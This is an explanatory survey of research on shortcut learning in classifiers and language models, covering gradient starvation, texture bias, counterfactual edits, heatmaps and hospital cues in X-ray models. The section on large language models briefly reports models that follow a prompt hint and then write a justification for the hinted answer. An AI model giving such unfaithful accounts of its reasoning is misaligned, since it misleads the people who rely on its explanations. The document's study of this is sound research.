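A network learns by correcting its errors. If one cue removes most of the errors early on, there is little left for other cues to correct. The loss function that most classifiers minimise in training shows how this works. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the network outputs a number f(x), whose sign is its answer. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive if the answer is right, and grows with the network's confidence. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the size of its slope is

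1 / (1 + e^m)

This factor scales how strongly an example changes the network. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, when the network's output favors neither class, but only 0.018 at a margin of 4. Suppose 950 of 1,000 photos of cows and camels have the usual background. If the network learns the background and reaches a margin of 4 on those 950, the sum of their factors falls from 475 to about 17. Those photos still show animals, but training on them now does little to make the network learn about the animals.

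This effect is called gradient starvation, a name from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then used only the horizontal position, which left its boundary very close to the points. Longer training and the usual remedies for overfitting didn't change this.

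Fading cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the exceptions push the network away from the shortcut. The 50 photos with an unusual background would have a margin of −4 and a factor of 0.982 each, so their factors would add up to 49, almost three times the total for the other 950 photos. This could teach the network about animals, but a large network can instead memorise the 50 photos by their incidental details.

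In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in a model simple enough to analyse. Each of their examples is a list of 300 numbers. One number equals the label, another is a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and the remaining 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model, which adds up the numbers with a weight for each, on 1,000 examples, and it got all of them right. On new examples where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it got less than 40% right, even though one number still equalled the label.

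This happens because, when many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, standard training moves towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut number is ten times as large as the perfect cue, so it needs only a tenth of the weight. The model can then fit the exceptions using the noise that happens to accompany them. Puli and colleagues prove that if the shortcut is large enough, the exceptions few enough and the noise plentiful enough, the shortcut has more influence than the perfect cue. They also prove that if every example must have the *same* margin and there are more examples than numbers in each one, the model can use only the perfect cue. They used this result to design loss functions that penalise overly large margins, which reduced shortcut learning on several image and text tasks.

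In this example, the shortcut adds no information beyond what the perfect cue provides. Tanaka and colleagues' definition requires a shortcut to add information in training, so it would exclude this one.

### Predictive cues and easy cues

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data with an intended cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a constant. Because the cues were correlated, even the statistically best classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they measured how much more a trained network relied on it than that classifier would.

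When both cues were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models showed little bias, unlike the linear model in Puli and colleagues' experiment, probably because these inputs contained no extra noise that could be used to memorise exceptions.

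In images, a feature's availability can depend on its size. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours both indicated the label. The network relied more on the circle when it covered more pixels. This might help explain why networks use backgrounds, which often take up more of a photo than the object does. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, networks used the background more than its predictivity justified. Making the bird larger or removing the colour from the background improved accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted. Outside such experiments, availability and predictivity are hard to separate. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a measure of a shortcut's availability rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the label.

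Networks also tend to rely on cues that need only a simple rule. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. They stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photo, so that one class had a 0 above a car and the other had a 1 above a truck. All four networks they trained used only the digit. Randomising the photos made almost no difference to the outputs, while randomising the digits lowered accuracy to chance. The photos were learnable, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

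This preference can lower accuracy even on ordinary test data. In a synthetic version, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while each of the complicated cues was always right. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy, but those trained with it used none of the complicated cues and reached only about 95%.

A model doesn't always take a shortcut in the data. Goyal and colleagues' network, for example, ignored the colour of the bars. Whether a model takes a shortcut also depends on the type of network and the training settings. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted shortcuts in images. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, tended not to rely entirely on the shortcuts if they learned in small steps. Vision transformers, which compare patches of the image with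 each other, ignored the real content almost completely when they had no information about where each patch was.

### Networks often encode what they do not use

A network that ignores the intended concept may never have learned it, or may have learned it and not used it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the second is common. They worked with Waterbirds, where 95% of the training pictures show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. Their method has three steps:

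1. Train a network on these pictures in the usual way.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the final activations into an answer.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which every combination of bird and background is equally common.

The earlier layers are unchanged, so the new layer can only reweight information the network already extracts. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly better than a leading method that retrains the whole network and requires the background of every training picture to be labeled. Average accuracy, with each combination weighted by how often it occurs in the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

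They also tested networks on birds against plain grey, without retraining anything. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group:

| Background matches the bird in training | Test pictures with backgrounds | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could tell the birds apart nearly as well as the other networks. It made mistakes when a misleading background influenced its prediction more than the bird did.

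These networks had an advantage because they had already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes many birds. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test on stacked images like Shah's, using networks with no earlier training. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on images whose halves conflicted. But a new last layer could classify the lower half with high accuracy if it showed clothing or a second digit. If it showed cars and trucks, this worked well only when the digit had mismatched the label in some training images, though 1% was enough. So the networks that ignored Shah's photos may have learned little about them.

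It is less certain that the balanced data caused the improvement. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* points out that retraining the last layer can improve accuracy on the worst group even if the new data are as unbalanced as the old.

A model can also score better on its worst group and still use the shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports similar results on Waterbirds, then tests the method on photos of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in that dataset have a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the neurons that the new layer relied on responded to the lesion when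 there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, so giving them more weight increases the influence of both. Le and colleagues inferred what the neurons responded to from heat maps of their activity, which they caution may be inaccurate.

BERT's failure on HANS may be a similar case. McCoy and colleagues note that BERT got 0% on the pairs that swap subject and object, although it did well on other tasks that require telling the two apart. But in *UNMASK*, a variant of last-layer retraining raised BERT's accuracy only from 9.5% to 27.2% where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, and from 1.4% to 6.2% where the subsequence heuristic fails. If BERT encodes the grammar it needs, this method could not get it to use most of that grammar in its answers.

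### Classifiers that model the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the input given each label, and picks the label with the highest p(x|y)·p(y). Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, expected generative classifiers to rely less on shortcuts because they have to model the whole input, not just a cue that predicts the label. To model photos of cows, for example, a generative classifier has to model the cow as well as the grass.

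They built image classifiers from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and text classifiers from language models that predict each word from the label and the words so far. They compared these with ordinary classifiers on five benchmarks. The scores are for the worst group, for data from a new source, or for both:

| Benchmark | Task | Ordinary | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
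| Waterbirds | Type of bird | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | 53.3% | 61.4% |

All the models started from nothing and none had information about the groups, so the Waterbirds figures are not comparable with Kirichenko's.

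As the theory predicts, the training signal from comments that fitted the shortcut soon vanished in the ordinary text classifier but grew slightly in the generative one. Learning to model text was not enough on its own, however. Li and colleagues also trained a model to predict both the text and the label, but with the label last, so that it still classified in the ordinary way. It did no better on the worst group than a model that predicted only the label (35.4% against 35.7%).

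These scores measure reliance only indirectly. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier was also better on ordinary test data (96.8% against 88.8%), so some of its advantage may come from recognising birds better in general. On CivilComments, it was worse on ordinary test data (79.8% against 90.6%). In a synthetic test where the intended cue was noisy, a simple generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one both on familiar data and when the shortcut failed. Generative classifiers also need a lot of computation to run, because they evaluate the input once for each possible label, and diffusion models need many passes for each.

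### Shortcuts in large language models

The figures for BERT and RoBERTa can't be extrapolated to current large language models, which are much more capable and can do many tasks without training on a labelled dataset for each. These newer models can pick up shortcuts from general training or from the prompt. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that a hint in the prompt, such as a famous professor's supposed opinion, can lead a model to choose the suggested option, right or wrong, and then write a justification for it.

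The 2026 paper studies a simpler version of this in language models trained on made-up arithmetic problems with written-out steps. When one number in the problem had certain values, the answer was partly predictable without the full calculation. Throughout training, the models skipped steps more often on those problems than on others. This suggests that a model can learn to reason step by step and still take a shortcut when one is available.

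Familiar meanings can also act as a shortcut. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that when de Leeuw and colleagues (2025) gave language models arithmetic in unfamiliar symbol systems, the models relied on associations they had already learned. It also notes that training on artificial causal problems can raise scores dramatically, but that an earlier study reporting such gains had not checked whether they came from reasoning or from shortcuts.

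This is harder to check for the leading commercial models than it was for BERT. McCoy and colleagues could count how many training pairs supported each heuristic and how many contradicted it. Outside researchers cannot do that for the commercial models, because the companies don't publish the training data.

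## What does changing the input reveal about the features a model uses?

HANS and the hand-edited premises both gave models inputs that ordinary data rarely contain. Researchers use such inputs in three main ways. They can measure a model's preference between two cues by putting the cues in conflict and seeing which one its answer follows. They can measure its dependence on a cue by suppressing that cue and seeing how much accuracy falls. Or they can estimate a concept's causal effect by changing only that concept in an input and comparing the two outputs.

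These measures can disagree about the same classifier. Suppose a classifier gives a photo 3 points if the animal looks like a cow and −3 if it looks like a camel, then adds 2 for grass or subtracts 2 for sand. It answers "cow" if the total is positive.

| Photo | Points | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 3 + 2 = 5 | Cow |
| Cow on sand | 3 − 2 = 1 | Cow |
| Cow on plain grey | 3 | Cow |
| Grass with no animal | 2 | Cow |

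Swapping the grass for sand lowers the total score from 5 to 1, so the background has a causal effect, and it would decide the answer in a photo where the animal was hard to make out. Looking only at the classifier's answers hides this effect. When the cues conflict, the answer follows the animal, so the classifier seems to prefer the animal completely. Suppressing either cue leaves the answer correct, so it seems to depend on neither.

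### Cats with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects by shape or mostly by texture, such as the pattern of fur or skin. Many researchers had assumed that the networks recognise objects much as people do, by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

The first test removed texture from the images. Networks trained on ImageNet photos did much worse than people on silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings. But the networks had not been trained on drawings, so either the unfamiliar style or the missing texture could explain the low scores.

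They therefore put the two cues in conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled the original photo "tabby cat" and the repainted one "Indian elephant". The picture's odd look would not explain why the network chose that particular label, just as discomfort could not explain why Hans tapped 14.

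The full test had 1,280 pictures, which combined 160 photos of objects with 48 textures from the same 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues used only photos and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly before the repainting. People saw the same pictures for a fraction of a second and then clicked on a category. The score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

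The preference seems to have come from the training data rather than the design of the networks. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. To check that the repainting had removed the local patterns, they used a network that can only add up evidence from patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The right class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary photos. This fell to 10.0% when they trained and tested it on repainted photos.

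### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The shape-bias formula leaves out answers that match neither cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network whose answers match the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. A network whose answers match the shape in 80% of pictures and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8, even though the first network's answers match neither cue in 90% of pictures.

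A network's shape bias can therefore rise just because the network gets worse at recognising texture. Something like this may have happened when Kim and colleagues stored the numbers inside several ResNets with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Accuracy on ordinary photos fell, but the shape bias went up.

The choice of labels also affects the result. These networks can name 1,000 classes, while the test has only 16 categories. If a network's best guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, and rabbit is not on the list, the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues measured the effect across a range of convolutional networks. With all labels allowed, the networks' top answer matched the shape in 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 0.16 with all labels and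 0.40 with the restricted list, both of which favour texture.

The pictures are also hard to read, as Geirhos and colleagues noted at the time. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in each picture, and the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. This could partly explain why people went by shape in the original experiment, but not why the networks went by texture.

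### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the pictures and the way people responded to them:

- The textures contained more than texture. They kept their colours and pieces of shape, especially for man-made objects, where the "texture" was often a crowd of the objects themselves, such as a wall of bottles.
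- The texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

Two of the original control experiments are relevant here. In one, Geirhos and colleagues cut the textures into the shapes of objects and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker, as we would expect if the second objection were right, although the researchers considered these pictures harder to interpret. In the other, they told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture. People still showed a substantial shape bias, so their preference didn't come only from how they understood the task. But this doesn't answer the third objection if they were looking at the same icons.

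Burgert and colleagues also object to the idea behind the test. A network may follow texture in a conflict because the texture stands out more, and still not need it to recognise an ordinary photo. To measure dependence, they took 800 photos from 16 categories, weakened one cue at a time and compared accuracy with that on the unaltered photos. People chose from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

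| Weakened cue | Method | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Smooth surfaces but keep edges | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Global shape | Shuffle the pieces of a 3 × 3 grid | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | Shuffle the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Colour | Convert to grey | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

They conclude that convolutional networks mainly rely on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this reliance.

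The gap between 79.5% and 27.6% probably overstates how much more the networks rely on shape than on texture, because the shuffling was more severe than the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues tested both methods on 800 ImageNet photos, using standard image measurements and nearly the same settings as in the experiment. The smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network might have lost much more accuracy if the smoothing had removed most of the texture. Stronger filters exist, but they also damage shape. A Gaussian blur, for example, left 35% of the texture and 66% of the shape.

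Shuffling also creates a grid of false edges, which could lower a network's accuracy regardless of the missing shape. Modern training often covers up or distorts parts of the pictures, so the better-trained network may have performed better because it had trained on similar pictures. Burgert and colleagues mention both possibilities. But the shuffled pieces keep their texture, so a network that used only texture should still have performed well, unless the false edges caused most of the drop in accuracy.

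The two experiments contradict each other less directly than their titles do. In an ordinary photo, shape and texture indicate the same class, so a network that uses both can lose one and still get the answer right, like the classifier that added up points for the cow and the grass. A network can therefore score well on smoothed images and still favour texture when shape and texture conflict. But a high score after smoothing is evidence against the stronger claim that the networks recognise objects by little other than texture.

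The features a network depends on also vary with its training data. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical and satellite images as well. The medical networks were the most sensitive to a loss of colour, and the satellite networks to a loss of texture, which makes sense if the satellite classes include fields and residential areas.

Kim and colleagues criticise this approach too, arguing that it doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still expresses its results as ratios. They also compared ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, some of which were intended to make networks use shape more. After that training, their own test showed the expected increase in shape preference, but the suppression test did not. However, this comparison assumes that the training worked as intended, which is what the tests are supposed to determine.

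Their own test shows a network one cue at a time. Pictures for shape have white outlines on black, and pictures for texture consist of rearranged patches from inside an object. There are ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries and cheetahs. For each picture, they find where the right class ranks among all the network's possible answers, and average the reciprocals of the ranks:

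sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/rank

First place counts as 1, second as 0.5 and hundredth as 0.01. Shape and texture have separate scores, so a network that is bad at both can now be distinguished from one that is good at both. Across the more and less precise versions of the ResNets, sensitivity to both shape and texture fell as precision fell.

Kim and colleagues then calculate preference from the two sensitivities. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on these pictures, compared with 0.77 on the older ones, so they agree with Burgert and colleagues that the network doesn't rely strongly on texture. However, this score compares how well the network recognises hourglasses from their outlines with how well it recognises strawberries from their surface. It doesn't show which cue would decide the answer in a photo that has both. Outlines on black are also the kind of unfamiliar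 picture that Geirhos and colleagues had wanted to avoid. Kim and colleagues reply that convolutional networks named the right class for 46% of their shapes and 63% of their textures, far more than on the conflict pictures.

The original result still holds as a measure of the networks' answers to a particular set of conflicting pictures. The evidence that the networks depended on texture to classify ordinary photos is much weaker.

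### Editing one concept in a text

Researchers can't filter sentiment out of a film review the way they can filter texture out of a photo, so to test text classifiers they often ask people to make small edits. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts edit test examples from ten datasets, usually so that the correct label changed. The edited versions of one example form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on that set if it gets all of them and the original right. This measure is demanding because, when an edit changes the correct label, a model that relies on a cue the editor left alone will tend to give both versions the same answer and get one wrong.

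BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original IMDb film reviews to 84.2% on the changed versions, and it got both versions right for 77.8% of the reviews. A program that analyses grammar did much worse, getting both sentences right in only 17.3% of 150 pairs. For example, the last phrase belongs with "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but with "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". Choosing between the two readings at random would get both sentences right 25% of the time, so the program must often have kept the same reading whatever came after "with".

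In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used edited reviews to train models as well as test them. Crowd workers rewrote IMDb reviews to reverse the sentiment, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8 and described a scene as one of the "wildest" instead of one of the "worst". A Bi-LSTM, an older type of network for text, scored 79.3% on the original reviews but 55.7% on the rewritten ones. BERT's score fell less, from 87.4% to 82.2%.

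Counterfactually augmented data combines original and rewritten examples. Trained on both, the Bi-LSTM scored 81.5% on the original reviews and 92.0% on the rewritten ones. Trained on the same number of original reviews alone, it scored only 80.4% and 59.6%, so the larger number of examples does not explain the improvement. The edits probably broke correlations between the label and irrelevant words. A simple word-based classifier trained on the originals treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. Workers mostly left the film's genre unchanged when they reversed a review's verdict, so these words now appeared with both labels.

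Both methods look at whether an answer changes. CEBaB, a dataset of restaurant reviews, also allows researchers to measure by how much. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, started with 2,299 reviews and had crowd workers rewrite them so that one aspect changed: the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. With the originals, this gave 15,089 texts, and five people rated each one from one to five stars. For every pair that differs in one aspect, the effect on a classifier f is

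f(edited review) − f(original review)

The average over pairs estimates the causal concept effect. The same subtraction on the human ratings shows how much the aspect matters to people. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for people and for BERT:

| Aspect | People | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
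| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT has captured the real effects. That is fair for food and noise, but a change in service shifts BERT's rating about 45% more than people's, and a change in ambiance about 37% more. A classifier can therefore rely on the right concepts but give them the wrong weight.

CEBaB can also be used to check tools that estimate such effects without edited text. Abraham and colleagues compared six of these tools, including TCAV, with a crude alternative that finds a real review with the desired combination of aspects and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for that review and the original. Only two of the six did as well as this alternative on any measure.

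### Telling a judge who wrote the text

Language models often act as judges that choose the better of two texts. This makes them classifiers with three possible outputs: first, second and tie. They are meant to base their choice on the quality of the texts. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether judges also respond to a label identifying the author of each text. This cue is unusually easy to edit because researchers can change the label without changing the text.

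Researchers showed five small open models pairs of summaries. Most pairs were paraphrases with the same content, both written by a single language model. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program. The researchers hid the labels, showed them, swapped them, or replaced them with impressive but meaningless badges. In another condition, they showed swapped labels, recorded the model's verdict, and then revealed the supposedly true labels. With a plain prompt, 76–85% of verdicts changed after this correction, depending on the model. When the models first had to write notes on the evidence, which they could not revise, only 5–22% changed.

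The labels may not account for all of that large difference. With a plain prompt and hidden labels, the verdicts split almost evenly between the two summaries, and swapping the labels moved hardly any verdicts towards the summary the labels favoured. Unless the swapped labels produced many ties, correcting them could have moved only about half of the verdicts towards the summary the corrected labels favoured, yet more than three quarters changed. Some models may have changed their verdicts simply because they were asked again. Asking again without changing the labels would test this.

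The right answer for two equally good summaries is a tie. The models almost never gave it with a plain prompt and hidden labels, but did so in 82–94% of cases with the notes. This probably explains part of the notes' success, since a model that calls a tie should be less likely to change its verdict. Using equally good summaries also limits what the experiment shows about reliance, because even a slight influence can decide between them. The same label might make no difference when one text is clearly better.

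### When an edit does more than intended

Most edits isolate a single concept less well than changing a label does. They can alter a second concept along with the intended one, or produce an input unlike anything in the training data. A drop in accuracy may then be unrelated to the concept being tested.

One control is to give people the same inputs. Members of Gardner's team who hadn't written the edits took some of the team's tests. They scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so BERT's drop was not because the edited reviews were harder to understand. On Quoref, a reading test about who or what a text refers to, their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4% while the model's fell from 70.5% to 55.4%, so harder questions may explain some of the model's loss. This control can't rule out that an input is strange only to a network, because people may handle such an input easily,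 as they do silhouettes.

Researchers can also check whether an edit made the intended change. For CEBaB, five crowd workers labelled each aspect of the finished reviews, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the editor's goal. Verifying that nothing else changed is harder. One way is to train a classifier to tell edited texts from originals, since it should fail if the edits left no trace. Kaushik and colleagues did this with BERT, which identified the rewritten film reviews with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

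The rewritten reviews had a style of their own. A simple word-based classifier scored 91.2% when trained and tested on rewritten reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained and tested on originals. The workers may have favoured the same obvious positive and negative words, much as the SNLI workers favoured negations. The change of style could therefore explain part of the Bi-LSTM's drop from 79.3% to 55.7%, although a drop to nearly chance is hard to explain by style alone.

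Another option is a placebo, a change that looks like the real one but carries no relevant information. The meaningless badges in the experiment with judges were placebos. With a plain prompt, they pulled the verdicts of at least three of the five models towards the summary the badges favoured. These models seem to respond to labels in general, not only to information about who wrote a text.

Even a clean edit tests only the features that the editor thought to change. Joshi and He (2021) illustrate this in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* with a picture caption about two children eating pizza. If editors always change "eating" to "drinking" to make a contradiction, a model can do well by using only the verbs, and fail when somebody changes "two" to "three". Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on inference pairs in which the only edits were insertions.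 It correctly labelled 79.3% of new pairs edited by insertion, but only 67.8% of pairs in which editors had replaced single words. Training on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs gave 75.2% on the replacement pairs. The crowd workers' edits also strengthened two familiar biases, towards word overlap and negation.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A model that fails one is not following the correct rule near that example, but a model that passes may still fail on an edit that nobody made. A failure also doesn't identify its cause. If an editor reverses a review's verdict and the model's answer stays the same, any of several hundred unchanged words may be responsible.

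## Can explanation tools find a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Swapping a background or rewriting a premise tests a feature that somebody already suspects. To find features to test, researchers often use explanation tools, which try to show what a trained classifier bases its answer on. For images, the most common tool is the heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the answer.

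### How a heatmap assigns credit

The simplest heatmaps use gradients. For each pixel, they show how much the score for "cow" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. This measures sensitivity to small changes, which is not the same as the pixel's contribution to the score. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score itself among the pixels. It starts from the output f(x) and works backwards. At each layer, it splits the relevance R_j of a neuron j among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

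R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) · R_j

Here z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel relevances add up to f(x).

Suppose a "cow" score of 6 comes from two neurons that contribute 4 and 2. The first neuron gets three quarters of its input from the grass and the rest from the cow, and the second gets all of its input from the cow. The grass then receives 3 points of credit, and the cow receives 1 + 2 = 3.

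This doesn't mean the score would fall by 3 without the grass, because neurons don't simply add up their inputs. A heatmap also shows only where the evidence is, not what it is. If the cow's flank is bright, the classifier could be using the flank's shape, colour or texture.

### The tag on the horse photos

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos, and both did well on the test photos of horses. The heatmaps for one, a neural network, were brightest over the horse and rider. Some heatmaps for the other, an older type called a Fisher vector classifier, were brightest in the lower left corner, over a small tag crediting the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

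The researchers then edited photos and confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag the heatmap had highlighted. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered that classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Since nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one by one, they also developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis:

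1. Make a heatmap for every photo of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group them by spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to find classes whose heatmaps form clearly separate groups, and have a person inspect those groups.

For the Fisher vector classifier, this produced four groups of horse photos. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the tag in the remaining two, one of upright photos and one of wide photos.

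The method also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound on the horses. The network only accepted square images, so the software padded the edges of the photos. On photos of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this, so the tool did find a shortcut that nobody suspected. But the clustering compares heatmaps by where they are bright, so it would probably have more trouble with a cue that appears in a different place in each photo or affects the whole image.

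### X-rays that reveal their hospital

Medical images contain many such cues. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

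| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The combined score is higher than the score for either hospital because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any signs of disease, but this doesn't help to rank X-rays from the same hospital. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore doesn't mean that the network was worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana. It did better there than networks trained on only one of the hospitals (0.725 and 0.756), though Indiana had only 39 cases, so all the Indiana figures are uncertain.

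A second experiment is better evidence of a shortcut. Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

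They also trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. These regions may have shared an effect of image processing or compression, which the heatmaps could not reveal. Another network perfectly distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards. The researchers learned why only when they looked at the images and saw that the emergency department's were stored with inverted colours.

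COVID-19 detectors could use even stronger cues. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built their training data the way several teams had, combining 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 X-rays of patients without it from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, which all came from one region, had a similar problem with images from the original sources.

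The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether these features mattered by editing the X-rays. Replacing the marker on a negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the log odds more than the marker did. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative X-ray raised the log odds by 6.57. Both effects are very large, but each figure comes from a single example.

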